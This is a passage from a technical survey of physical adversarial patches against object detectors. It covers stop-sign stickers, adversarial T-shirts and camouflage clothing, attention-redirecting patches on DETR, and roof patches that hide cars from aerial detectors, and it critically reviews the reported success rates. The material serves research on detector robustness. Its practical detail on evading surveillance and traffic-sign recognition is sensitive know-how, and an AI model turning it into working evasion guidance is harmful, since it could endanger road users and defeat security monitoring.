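They therefore tried to keep the filters and train the detector to use them differently. For each detection, they calculate how strongly its score depends on each position in the feature map of the 16th layer. They scale these strengths to add up to 1 and add a term to the training loss:

L_context = − Σ β(i, j), summed over positions inside the box

where β(i, j) is the scaled strength at position (i, j). If 70% of the dependence lies inside the box, the term is −0.7, and if all of it does, the term reaches its minimum of −1. The limit thus adapts to the size of each object, while 1 × 1 filters restrict large and small objects alike.

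A simpler method is to make context unreliable. Saha and colleagues cut objects out of some training photographs and pasted them into others, so that a cow might appear in a living room. The table compares these methods under attacks with one patch per class:

| Detector | Clean mAP | mAP under attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard YOLOv2 | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.6 |
| Context penalty at layer 16 | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.3 |
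| Context penalty on pixels | 65.80 | 48.97 | 16.8 |
| Objects pasted out of context | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.3 |
| 1 × 1 filters in later layers | 59.55 | 59.57 | 0.0 |

The penalty at layer 16 almost halved the drop in AP caused by the patch and lowered AP on clean images by less than one point. For people, it raised AP under attack only slightly, from 65.2% to 67.05%. Some vulnerability remains because each position at layer 16 already depends on pixels from a wider area, which can extend outside the box. Penalising the dependence on pixels performed much worse on both clean and attacked images, although it should address this problem more directly. Pasting objects out of context reduced the drop further, but the detector was considerably less accurate on images without a patch.

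### Patches that redirect attention

Transformer-based detectors have no comparable limit on distance. In DETR, one of the first, every position in the feature map can draw information from every other position. The network compares a "query" from one position with a "key" from each of the others and turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1. If 625 positions have equal similarity, each gets a weight of 0.16%. If a patch raises the similarity of its key from 0 to 10 while the others stay at 0, its weight rises to 97%, however far away it is.

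Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, added a loss term that increases the similarity between the patch's key and all queries. They placed a 64 × 64 pixel patch, less than 0.64% of the image, near the top left corner of 100 COCO images and trained it to make DETR classify objects as background. The mAP of one version of DETR fell from 54.41% to 31.76% with an ordinary loss and to 2.07% with the attention term. They ignored boxes that lay mostly on the patch, so false boxes there don't explain the result. Three other versions kept an mAP between 4.19% and 21.03%. This attack differs from proposal capture because the patch draws the network's attention to itself before the network computes any box scores.

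In Deformable DETR, each query attends to only a few positions, such as four, which the network selects for each image. Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, found that the earlier attack on attention did not work against this design. They instead used one patch to direct the queries to a second patch, which contains the pattern meant to cause errors. Altering less than 1% of the image reduced AP on COCO to 0%. Both attacks require access to the detector's weights.

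### Patch size and position on YOLOv3

For convolutional detectors, a patch also has to work when its position changes slightly. Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, tested this on YOLOv3 with a patch that lowers the objectness scores of all boxes in the image. They measure success by counting boxes:

success = max( 0, 1 − boxes with the patch / boxes with a white patch )

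and average this over all test images. If the detector draws ten boxes with a white patch and three with the optimised one, the success rate for that image is 70%. Because of the white control, objects that the patch merely covers do not count as successes. False boxes lower the success rate instead of raising it, unlike in tests that use mAP. The confidence threshold was 0.5.

In a test on only eight images, patches smaller than 60 × 60 pixels never exceeded 50%, while a 100 × 100 pixel patch exceeded 90%. Pavlitskaya and colleagues chose the larger patch, which covers 5.78% of the image, for their remaining experiments on 5,000 COCO images.

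A patch trained at the centre of the image had a 95% success rate in exactly that position. Moving the patch by even one pixel reduced the rate to around 18%. YOLOv3 shrinks the image in several steps that skip every other position, so a one-pixel shift changes how the pattern lines up with these steps. A patch trained in one place can depend on this alignment, which is probably why the success rate fell so abruptly.

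Training at random positions raised the success rate to 72.1%, and to 73.5% when the position also varied between the images in each batch. The second gain is smaller than the variation between runs with different random seeds, which reached 3.75 points. Starting at the centre and gradually widening the area in which the patch could appear gave slightly lower rates of 68.3% and 69.2%.

These rates include patches that lie on objects, since a patch at the centre of a photograph often covers part of the main object and one at a random position sometimes does. The white control accounts for the effect of covering an object, but not for any greater effect an optimised pattern may have there. Saha and colleagues excluded such overlaps, but they trained and tested their patches in the same corner, so those patches may be just as sensitive to a small shift in position.

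## Printed patches on stop signs

Much of the early work on printed patterns used stop signs, which are flat, easy to print at full size and important to self-driving cars. In 2017, a group that included Ivan Evtimov and Kevin Eykholt made posters and stickers that caused image classifiers to misread a stop sign. Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the group's photographs and videos in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

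Lu and colleagues' explanation was that the classifiers received small pictures, 32 × 32 pixels, probably cropped closely around the sign. Cropping and resizing make a distant sign as large as a near one and remove much of its slant, so the pattern always reaches the classifier at about the same size and in the same place. A detector has to find the sign first, and its boxes are often slightly off, but it can also use the sign's surroundings. The same objection applies to some recent tests. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two printed bars on a speed-limit sign made standard classifiers fail in 10 of 16 cases, but no detector had to find the sign.

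Nobody had optimised the 2017 signs against a detector, so the experiment only tested whether an attack on classifiers carries over. Lu and colleagues claimed only that there was no evidence yet of a printed pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune. They had already tried to make such a pattern, and described the attempt in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai et al., 2017). They used three methods to compute patterns against YOLO and printed the results on A4 paper. From half a metre away, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered prints and between 29% and 57% of the altered ones, depending on the method. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered prints and between 27% and 33% of the altered ones. They concluded that distance destroys the pattern, but YOLO missed most of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres too, so an attack could have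 had little further effect. They also hadn't trained the patterns to withstand changes of size or angle.

Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, corrected this by optimising each pattern against Faster R-CNN over 60 video frames. They printed three patterns, stuck them on a real sign and filmed it from a passing car. Faster R-CNN found the signs with the two milder patterns in 54% of frames, the same as for an unaltered sign nearby. It found the sign with the most extreme pattern in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for the unaltered one. The unaltered sign was 20 inches wide and the altered ones were 30 inches, so the comparison probably understates the effect of all three patterns.

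The extreme pattern hid the sign from Faster R-CNN better against trees than against the sky. In front of trees, the detector found the sign with the pattern in 13 of 77 frames and the unaltered sign in 71 of 77. Against the sky, the counts were 65 of 132 and 80 of 128. Lu and colleagues suspect that the dark pattern blended into the trees. Patterns that covered only part of the sign rarely worked, even when applied digitally, and worked only on distant signs.

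### Posters and stickers against YOLOv2

Eykholt and colleagues had more success with patterns that covered only part of the sign. They optimised a poster that covers the sign's whole face and a sticker version with two rectangles, one near the top and one near the bottom. Their YOLOv2 scores 19 × 19 × 5 = 1,805 candidate boxes, and the loss is the highest stop-sign probability among them. As written in the paper, this loss leaves out the objectness score, so it is the same kind of class loss that hid the fewest people in Thys and colleagues' comparison. But it suits Eykholt and colleagues' measure of success, which counts any frame where YOLOv2 draws no "stop sign" box, even if it gives the sign the wrong label. They do not say how often YOLOv2 mislabelled the sign.

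They put the prints on a real sign and filmed for several seconds, starting about 9 metres away and moving closer until the sign had left the picture. They also ran Faster R-CNN on the videos as a black-box test. The table gives the share of frames without a "stop sign" box:

| Setting | YOLOv2, poster | YOLOv2, stickers | Faster R-CNN, poster | Faster R-CNN, stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 85.6% (202 of 236) | 85.0% (210 of 247) | 85.9% (189 of 220) | 58.9% (146 of 248) |
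| Outdoors | 72.5% (156 of 215) | 63.5% (146 of 230) | 40.2% (84 of 209) | 18.9% (47 of 249) |

The stickers were almost as effective as the poster on YOLOv2 but transferred much less well to Faster R-CNN. Even the poster's transfer may look better than it was, because YOLOv2 ran at a confidence threshold of 0.1 and Faster R-CNN at 0.8. A stop-sign box with a score of 0.5 therefore counts as a detection for YOLOv2 but a miss for Faster R-CNN. Eykholt and colleagues also give no counts for an unaltered sign or for plain stickers of the same size, and they don't explain why the frame totals differ between the two detectors.

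YOLOv2 often detected the sign again when the camera came so close that the stickers began to leave the picture. An earlier paper on the stickers, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), put this distance at about a metre, too close for a car to react. The attack also failed in poor light, at long distances and at sharp angles, when the camera captured the sign's shape, colour and lettering but not the details of the pattern.

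### Missed signs and relabelled signs

Chen and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN with access to its weights, and their results separate missed signs from relabelled ones. Their loss averages over the m proposals that survive pruning:

L = (1/m) Σ ℓᵣ + c · ‖P − P₀‖²

Here ℓᵣ is small when the classifier gives proposal r the label the attacker wants, and P₀ is a normal stop sign. A smaller weight c allows a stronger but more conspicuous pattern. They changed only the red area so that people could still read the white lettering. They designed one pattern to get the label "person", another to get "sports ball", and a third to get any result other than "stop sign".

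Chen and colleagues photographed each printed sign indoors from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. With a threshold of 0.3, "stop sign" was not the top label in 39 of the 45 photographs of the three stronger prints. In 37 of those 39, Faster R-CNN detected a person, a sports ball, a cake or a clock instead, and it drew no box in only the other two. At 60 degrees, it recognised all three signs, probably because the optimisation had not included such steep angles.

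They then drove towards the signs in a car park from about 60 metres away, with an unaltered sign beside each printed one:

| Pattern | Frames | "Stop sign" | Wrong label | No box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| "Sports ball" | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any other result | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

When the sign was altered, Faster R-CNN drew no box around it in 53%, 64% and 98% of frames, far more than indoors. It detected the unaltered sign in every frame, so distance and lighting alone can't explain the misses.

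Distance may account for part of this difference. Faster R-CNN began to detect a sports ball as the car came closer, so the pattern on a distant sign was apparently clear enough to suppress "stop sign" but not to produce a ball. The third pattern is harder to explain. Faster R-CNN labelled it a clock with 99% confidence from 3 to 6 metres indoors, but never during the drive. The same print can therefore make the detector mislabel a sign in one setting and miss it in another.

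The patterns transferred unevenly to seven other detectors, none of them a YOLO model. Each detector found a stop sign in at least 12 of the 15 indoor photographs of the third pattern. For the "person" pattern, the number ranged from 1 to 15, depending on the detector.

### Distance, angle and the pole

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, wanted stickers that would work from further away and at wider angles. Their loss for hiding a sign is

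L = o + s + 0.1 / D

where o is the objectness score of the box on the sign and s its stop-sign score. D measures how much the stickers change the detector's internal features at the sign, compared with an unaltered sign in the same picture. The last term rewards the stickers for disturbing these features in the early layers as well as the final scores. Zhao and colleagues also trained on realistic scenes that they found with an image search, with the sign at the roadside and on its pole.

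In a test that approached the sign head-on from 25 to 5 metres, realistic scenes raised the share of frames in which the attack fooled YOLOv3 from 31% to 53%, and adding the feature term raised it to 60%. In a digital test on 10,000 images, the success rate was about 90% when the stickers covered 20% of the sign and 97% when they covered 25%, so the printed tests used stickers in this size range.

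Outdoors, the stickers had a higher average success rate at 20 to 25 metres (89%) than at 10 to 15 metres (70%), and a higher rate at an angle of 60 degrees (83%) than head-on (60%). Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect of distance to YOLOv3, which detects small signs with less confidence and so is easier to fool. To check whether the effect of angle had a similar cause, they filmed an unaltered sign and found that YOLOv3 detected it nearly as well from the side as head-on.

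Their best-known figure, 92.4%, comes from an indoor test on YOLOv3. The surroundings made a large difference:

| Detector | Indoors, no pole | Indoors, with pole | Outdoors, no pole | Outdoors, with pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 100% | 92.4% | 76.6% | 53% |
| Faster R-CNN | 91.1% | 75.1% | 81% | 67% |

The attack on YOLOv3 succeeded in only about half of the frames when the stop sign was outdoors on a pole, as real signs are. Both detectors evidently use the pole to help recognize the sign, so a laboratory test on an unmounted sign can make a patch look much more effective than it would be on a road.

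Colour also mattered. Stickers in shades of red, chosen to blend in with the sign, fooled either detector in only about 30% of outdoor frames. Stickers made on Faster R-CNN transferred to other detectors in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames, while those made on YOLOv3 mostly transferred in less than 20%. One might expect the reverse from Eykholt and colleagues' poster.

Zhao and colleagues also drove past the sign with a phone filming from inside the car. On a straight road, the success rate was 75% at 6 km/h and 72% at 30 km/h. At a crossroads, where the car turned left, it was 64% and 60%.

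### Counting frames on a single flat object

These percentages do not show when the detector found the sign. Suppose a car approaches at constant speed from 25 metres away and the detector misses the sign in 72% of frames. If all the misses come first, it detects the sign in every frame from 7 metres onward but in none before that. If the misses are spread evenly, it detects the sign in roughly one frame in four from the start. A driving system might stop in time in the second case but not in the first. Zhao and colleagues found that hiding worked better at long range in the driving tests too, so their results are probably closer to the first case.

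They also report the best success rate over any 100 consecutive frames (3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second), which they consider enough to mislead a car. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers 25 metres in 3 seconds, so a whole approach at that speed would contain fewer than 100 frames. The indoor recording with 784 frames corresponds to about walking pace.

The 236 frames in Eykholt and colleagues' indoor poster test are not independent trials, because neighbouring frames look almost the same. They all come from a few seconds of one approach to the sign, with one print, one camera and one kind of light. Such a test can show that a printed pattern works on that sign over a range of distances. Estimating how often it would work elsewhere requires many separate approaches, each counted as one trial.

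Stop signs are also easier to attack than most objects. They are flat and rigid, so a simple change of perspective describes how the pattern looks from any position. All signs of the same design look alike, so one pattern fits them all. A patch on a shirt, by contrast, has to work despite folds and differences between wearers. However, *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) points out that people easily notice changes to a sign's uniform surface.

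### Recent tests and plain squares

Several sign tests from 2025 and 2026 cover only a few conditions. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* reports that a DPatch lowered YOLOv3's confidence in a stop sign from 1.00 to 0.82 digitally, but only to 0.99 when printed. *SwitchPatch* (2025) describes a pattern meant to hide the sign only when a traffic cone is present. The experimenters photographed the pattern from 5 metres.

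Two papers on defences tested patched signs with a moving vehicle. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a car approached a printed sign from 50 metres, and the pattern fooled the detector it was optimised against at 25 and 20 metres. A second network, which outlines objects instead of drawing boxes around them, still found the sign at both distances. In *AdROD* (2026), a vehicle approached a patched sign from 20 metres, and the patch took effect at frame 126 of the recording.

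None of these results shows how well a plain piece of paper would have worked. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that covering a stop sign with a bag or knocking it over is much easier than computing a pattern for it.

D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (*Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, 2026) used a QCar, a small model car with a camera and an onboard computer, to compare printed patches with plain squares. They trained the detector on traffic signs pasted into scenes from the car's camera. An image-generating network produced the patches, which started out as pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear. They optimised the patches against YOLOv5m and tested them on the smaller YOLOv5n, so the attack had to transfer between two sizes of the same design.

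They combined three patch sizes and three positions on the sign with five distances between 0.30 and 0.90 metres, and used white and black squares as controls. The car and the sign stood still for 15 seconds in each test. The table gives the average change in the confidence for "stop sign", calculated from their results for the two squares and the three patches:

| Distance | Confidence, no patch | Small squares | Small patches | Large squares | Large patches |
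|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | +0.01 | −0.18 | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The small patches at 0.30 metres give the clearest evidence that the pattern matters. They lowered confidence by 0.18, while plain squares of the same size had almost no effect. At that distance, large plain squares caused most of the drop that large patches did. From 0.45 metres onwards, the patches had no consistent advantage over the squares, and at 0.60 metres a large black square lowered confidence more than any of the three large patches.

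The effect of distance is the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found. One likely reason is that YOLOv5n's confidence score for the unaltered sign was highest at the longest distance, whereas YOLOv3 had difficulty detecting distant signs. The patch also shrinks quickly in the image, with a large one filling 14.2% of it at 0.30 metres and an expected 1.6% or so at 0.90 metres.

D'Urso and colleagues averaged the three patch positions in their table, so the results do not show which position on the sign works best. A plot of the separate results shows that position and size together made a considerable difference at any given distance. The researchers report the detector's confidence instead of missed frames. The lowest average confidence for any patch was about 0.40. Eykholt and colleagues give YOLOv2's default threshold as 0.25, and at that threshold the detector would still have reported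 the sign in a typical frame.

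## Printed patches and clothing worn by people

People are a harder target than stop signs because they vary in size, skin colour, clothing and pose. Thys and colleagues add that a person looks different from behind, can appear against almost any background, and has no fixed spot for a patch. A patch on the chest also leaves the head, hands and legs in view, and the detector can still use these to recognise the person. A pattern printed on a shirt bends as the wearer walks.

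### Where the patch sits on the body

Thys and colleagues tested their printed patch by filming people holding it, and gave no counts of how often it worked. They wrote that it seemed to work quite well, but that holding it in the correct position seemed to be important.

The patch works less well off-centre because the training program always pasted it at the centre of a person's box. The random transformations did not include a shift, so the optimisation never covered a patch held too high or too far to one side. In the digital test, the patch was also usually off-centre when YOLOv2 still detected someone.

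Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DePatch*, later measured how well such patterns work in print. They attached posters to the T-shirts of three people of different ages and heights and took 36 frames from each video, which gives 108 images per condition. They compared older patterns with their own, which they trained by erasing random blocks in each round so that the remaining blocks had to work alone. In an ordinary patch, they argue, every part depends on the others, and damage to one part can disable the whole. The table gives success rates on YOLOv2:

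| Condition | Pattern by the 2019 method of Thys and colleagues | Pattern from Xu and colleagues | DePatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m away | 12% | 22% | 70% |
| 3 m away | 59% | 67% | 90% |
| 4.5 m away | 0% | 17% | 83% |
| One hand over the poster | 2% | 69% | 96% |
| Both hands over the poster | 0% | 8% | 81% |
| Outdoors | 25% | 8% | 57% |

The 2019 method worked in more than half of the frames at 3 metres and in none at 4.5 metres, so a short film at a favourable distance can look very convincing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Xu and colleagues' pattern, which was meant for cloth, because Cheng and colleagues copied it from the published paper and put it on a poster.

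The success rates also count frames in which the detector drew a box in the wrong place. A frame is a success if the detector's confidence is below 0.5 or its box overlaps the person with an IoU below 0.5. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their pattern sometimes produces misplaced "person" boxes, so the detector did not necessarily miss the wearer in 90% of the frames at 3 metres. They also give no real-world figures for a plain poster.

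### Posters and sweatshirts in photographs

Wu and colleagues distinguished these outcomes by grading each result as a success, a partial success or a failure. A partial success, in which a box covers less than half of the person, could still set off an alarm.

They photographed each of ten posters at 15 places, from two distances and with the poster held at two heights. This gave 600 photographs, and they took another 30 without a poster. Four posters carried their strongest patterns: one trained on YOLOv2 alone, two trained on groups of detectors, and one trained on YOLOv2 and then on R50-FPN, the version of Faster R-CNN with a feature pyramid. Three more carried variants of the YOLOv2 pattern. The other three were controls: a white poster, the YOLOv2 pattern upside down, and a detail from a Seurat painting of people with umbrellas, which looks rather like the YOLOv2 pattern.

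The optimised posters lowered both average precision (AP) and the number of people detected compared with the controls, which included the upside-down pattern. The YOLOv2 pattern lowered AP the most overall.

R50-FPN was the most robust detector and lost only a little AP to the posters, even though the YOLOv2 pattern had cut its AP by about three quarters when pasted digitally into photographs. Training for three of the posters had used R50-FPN or a retrained copy of it, so unfamiliarity with the detector can't fully explain the result, but none of the posters was trained against a Faster R-CNN model alone.

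FCOS was the most vulnerable. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a poster hides the centre of the body, which this anchor-free detector relies on to place its boxes. But the control posters also hid the centre and did not fool FCOS, so covering the centre is not enough on its own.

A YOLOv2 pattern made without random rotations, shifts or lighting changes was weaker by AP, but the difference was smaller by success rate. A pattern trained on INRIA pedestrians instead of COCO photographs had a high success rate on YOLOv2 but transferred less well to other detectors.

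For the clothing test, Wu and colleagues took 360 photographs, including controls, of a person in eight different shirts at ten places, from the front and back and from two distances. Four of the shirts carried the YOLOv2 pattern in one of two sizes, printed either once or mirrored to cover the whole shirt. These shirts hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but did not transfer well to other detectors. The smaller print was less effective than the larger one. Mirroring the pattern did not make it less effective, even though it was not trained for mirroring.

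Each shirt appears in about 40 photographs. If these were independent trials, a success rate of 50% would be consistent with a true rate of about 35% to 65%. The real uncertainty is larger, because four photographs were taken in each place and all of them seem to show the same wearer. The test shows that a printed sweatshirt can hide someone from YOLOv2 in a variety of ordinary places, but not how much the rate would change with a taller wearer or a looser fit.

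### A T-shirt on people who walk

Xu and colleagues printed patterns on white T-shirts and filmed the wearer walking with one or two people in normal clothes. They counted an attack as successful in a frame only if the detector missed the wearer and still found the normally dressed person, so frames in which the detector simply worked badly did not count.

They compared three ways of making the pattern: their full method with the cloth warps measured on a checkerboard shirt, the same method without the warps, and the method of Thys and colleagues run on the same training videos. The table gives the share of successful frames:

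| Detector | Pattern | Indoors | Outdoors | New places and wearers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 2019 method | 19% | 17% | 17% | 18% |
| YOLOv2 | without warps | 39% | 36% | 34% | 37% |
| YOLOv2 | with warps | 64% | 47% | 59% | 57% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2019 method | 15% | 16% | 12% | 14% |
| Faster R-CNN | without warps | 27% | 25% | 25% | 26% |
| Faster R-CNN | with warps | 50% | 42% | 48% | 47% |

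On YOLOv2, the warps account for 20 of the 39 points between the 2019 method and the full method. The remaining 19 must come from other differences, such as how each method handles printed colours. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower rates outdoors to changing light and other variation. The success rate in new places with new wearers is only slightly below the indoor rate, which is encouraging for the attacker.

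These rates depend on a high confidence threshold of 0.7. According to the supplement to *Adversarial T-shirt*, both detectors still found more than 97% of people in normal clothes at this threshold. The shirt would presumably have hidden its wearer less often at the threshold of 0.4 that Thys and colleagues used.

According to the supplement, the printed test used 928 frames from 24 videos, six in each of four places. Two of these places, a lift and a hallway, were also settings for the training videos. The test covered six shirts, with three patterns for each of two detectors. If the videos were divided evenly among the shirts, each shirt appeared in only four videos and about 155 frames. As with the stop-sign recordings, the number of videos is a better guide to the amount of evidence than the number of frames. The difference between 18% and 57% is so large and consistent that the choice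 of videos alone is unlikely to explain it, but that choice could easily explain the gap between 59% in new places and 64% indoors.

Viewing angle and distance severely limited the attack. On YOLOv2, the shirt worked well up to an angle of 20 degrees and a distance of 4 metres. Its success rate fell sharply at 30 degrees. Xu and colleagues explain that part of the pattern disappears from view, as one would expect on a curved chest. Narrowing is unlikely to be the main cause, since a flat pattern looks only 13% narrower at that angle. Beyond 7 metres, the camera could no longer record the pattern clearly.

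In the digital test, shirt patterns trained against one detector succeeded against the other only 10% to 13% of the time. A pattern trained on a weighted combination of both detectors had success rates of 53% on YOLOv2 and 47% on Faster R-CNN, compared with 74% and 61% for patterns trained separately for each detector.

### Why cloth warps helped one shirt and hurt another

Wu and colleagues also trained a pattern with cloth warps, and it did worse than their ordinary YOLOv2 pattern on both posters and shirts. Both groups used thin-plate splines, so the results seem to conflict. Neither group tested the other's warps, so any explanation has to be inferred from the differences between their methods.

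The most important difference is probably the source of the warps. Xu and colleagues fitted theirs to real shirts on people in motion, while Wu and colleagues used random "crumpling". If many of the random distortions never occur on a real shirt, making the patch withstand them weakens it without any benefit.

The tests also differed in how much they favored patterns trained for bending. Such training gives no advantage on a poster held flat. The shirts in Wu and colleagues' photographs did bend, but their warp-trained pattern had already done worse than others in the digital test, before it was on cloth. This supports their explanation that the warps made training harder. In Xu and colleagues' digital test, by contrast, the pattern followed the measured movement of a shirt, and leaving out the warps lowered success on YOLOv2 from 74% to 48%.

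Xu and colleagues' further tests on YOLOv2 make the disagreement look smaller. They filmed five new people with two phones, in different postures and in busier places:

| Situation | Without warps | With warps |
|---|---|---|
| Crouching | 27% | 53% |
| Running on the spot | 52% | 63% |
| Sitting | 26% | 32% |
| Office | 69% | 73% |
| Car park | 53% | 65% |
| Crossroads | 51% | 54% |

The warps nearly doubled the success rate for a crouching person, whose shirt folds a lot, but added only three or four points in the office and at the crossroads. If the benefit varies this much with the situation, photographs of a person in a sweatshirt could easily show none. Sitting also hides part of the shirt, and training on folds can't restore the hidden part of the pattern. Covering the shirt with a hand could defeat the attack for the same reason.

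### A screen on cardboard cut-outs

Differences in how people stand make it hard to compare patches fairly. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* describes a test that avoids this problem. The experimenters put a flat screen on life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities, including Taylor Swift and Danny DeVito, and showed one patch after another on it. The pose, lighting and patch position stayed the same. A black screen and a pattern of random noise served as controls.

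The purpose was to test patches that lose less of their effect with distance. During training, the new method groups pixels of similar colour and position into small areas of uniform colour, and the optimiser adjusts the edges and colours of these areas. This avoids fine detail that a distant camera would blur. In the digital test on INRIA, the better of two such patterns reduced YOLOv2's AP to 16.28%, compared with 24.97% for the 2019 method and 92.23% for random noise.

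In the laboratory, the camera filmed the cut-outs from 2 to 9 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down. The new patterns lowered YOLOv2's score more than the 2019 method did at most distances and angles. All the optimised patterns tended to weaken with distance, though their effect showed large, unexplained jumps. They were usually strongest from the front but sometimes worked at extreme angles. The screen stays flat, so no part of the pattern curves out of view as it does on a T-shirt.

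The cut-outs became harder to detect with distance even with a black screen, so a low score at 9 metres is evidence of a strong patch only if the controls score higher. The experiment also measured the average of the highest score in each frame, so it doesn't show how often the detector would have missed the cut-out.

Such a test is good for ranking patches under identical conditions, but it is weaker evidence of how they perform on people. A smaller trial with real wearers gave less favourable results. The new pattern and the 2019 method both sometimes suppressed detection, but they failed in most of the shifted and rotated positions. The experimenters also tested their patterns physically on other detectors but left out the results because the patterns transferred too weakly. In digital tests, the same patterns had transferred well to the two smallest YOLOv5 models, reducing AP to between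 27% and 44%.

### TriPatch at close range

Yan and colleagues printed their 2026 patch, TriPatch, as a 24 cm square. They tested it at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, with the wearer facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side, and ran 20 trials in each of the nine settings. They report that the patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres and from the front, and that it reached "acceptable" success rates at 30 degrees. They do not name the detector they used for this test or give results for a plain square.

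Yan and colleagues describe 1.5 metres as far range for surveillance, but it is the shortest distance in Cheng and colleagues' test, where most patterns failed at 4.5 metres. The patch's small size matters too, although the short distance partly makes up for it. At 1.5 metres, a 24 cm square looks as large to the camera as Thys and colleagues' 40 cm square does at 2.5 metres. The TriPatch test does not show how the patch would perform across a room or from a camera near the ceiling.

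Twenty trials per setting also leave a wide margin of error. Eighteen successes would be compatible with a true rate between about 68% and 99%, even if the trials were independent. Trials with the same wearer, print and camera in the same room are not independent, and repeating them mostly shows that the result is stable in that room. Measuring how well the patch works on people in general would require more wearers and more places, with fewer trials of each.

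### Clothes with the pattern all over

A single patch on the chest does not work when the wearer turns around. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, therefore designed a repeating texture, printed it on cloth and had T-shirts, skirts and dresses made from it. Some part of the pattern is visible to the camera whichever way the wearer faces. Exact placement also matters less, because the tailor can cut the cloth anywhere.

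Cheng and colleagues tested clothes with this texture and clothes with a repeating version of their own pattern against YOLOv2. The older texture succeeded in 81% of frames taken from all around the wearer, and theirs in 96%, averaged over a dress, a long-sleeved shirt and a short-sleeved shirt. At 4.5 metres, the rates were 33% and 86%, and outdoors they were 63% and 69%. Misplaced boxes count as successes here too. The clothes did much better than posters with the same patterns, but they cover far more of the body.

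Camouflage clothing from *AdvTiles* (2026) had a success rate above 90% from most angles around the wearer, while the success rate of an earlier adversarial camouflage varied greatly with the angle. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect, so covering the whole body in a busy pattern is not enough to hide the wearer from a detector.

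## Printed patches on cars

A car is rigid, so a printed patch keeps its shape, as it does on a stop sign. But a car has a front, a back, two sides and a roof, while only the front of a stop sign matters. A flat patch on a car door looks half as wide from 60 degrees to one side and isn't visible from directly in front of the car.

Overhead photographs always show a car's roof, but the whole car covers few pixels. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give the scale of two sets of overhead photographs in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*: 15 cm per pixel for COWC, taken from aircraft, and 30 cm per pixel for xView, taken from satellites. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide measures 30 × 12 pixels in COWC and 15 × 6 in xView. A patch 1.2 m square on its roof measures 8 × 8 pixels in COWC and 4 × 4 in xView, which leaves little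 room for a pattern.

### Roof patches filmed from 40 and 60 metres

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on COWC to find cars from above. They attacked it on a street seen from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 m up, and in a car park filmed by a drone at 60 m. For each place, they optimised separate patches on several hundred photographs taken there, using the maximum objectness loss of Thys and colleagues.

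The roof patch was a 1,189 × 841 mm sheet. There were also three strips for the street, each 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide, which lie on the ground around three sides of the car. A driver can park inside this pattern without altering the car.

Du and colleagues filmed three cars with and without the prints. The table gives the average objectness score with the patch divided by the average without it, so 0.25 means that three quarters of the score has gone:

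| Place | Patch | Car | Parked in sun | Parked in shade | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | roof | grey | 0.251 | 0.255 | 0.343 |
| Street | roof | white | 0.285 | 0.197 | 0.286 |
| Street | around the car | grey | 0.429 | – | – |
| Street | around the car | white | 0.748 | – | – |
| Car park | roof | grey | 0.509 | – | – |
| Car park | roof | white | 0.746 | – | – |
| Car park | roof | blue | – | 0.208 | – |

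On the street, shade strengthened the attack on the white car but made no difference to the attack on the grey one. In the car park, the patch worked far better in the shade, but the blue car was the only one there, so either the car or the light could explain the difference.

Cars without patches scored above 0.9 in Du and colleagues' car park example. A ratio of 0.746 would lower the white car's score to about 0.67, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still report it. On the street, a ratio of 0.25 would lower the score to about 0.23, and the same detector would miss the car. But the ratio is an average, so it would also be 0.25 if the car scored 0.9 in a quarter of the frames and zero in the rest, and the detector would then find the car in one frame out of four. Du and colleagues also plotted how often the detector found each car with a roof patch, and the rates varied considerably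 between cars.

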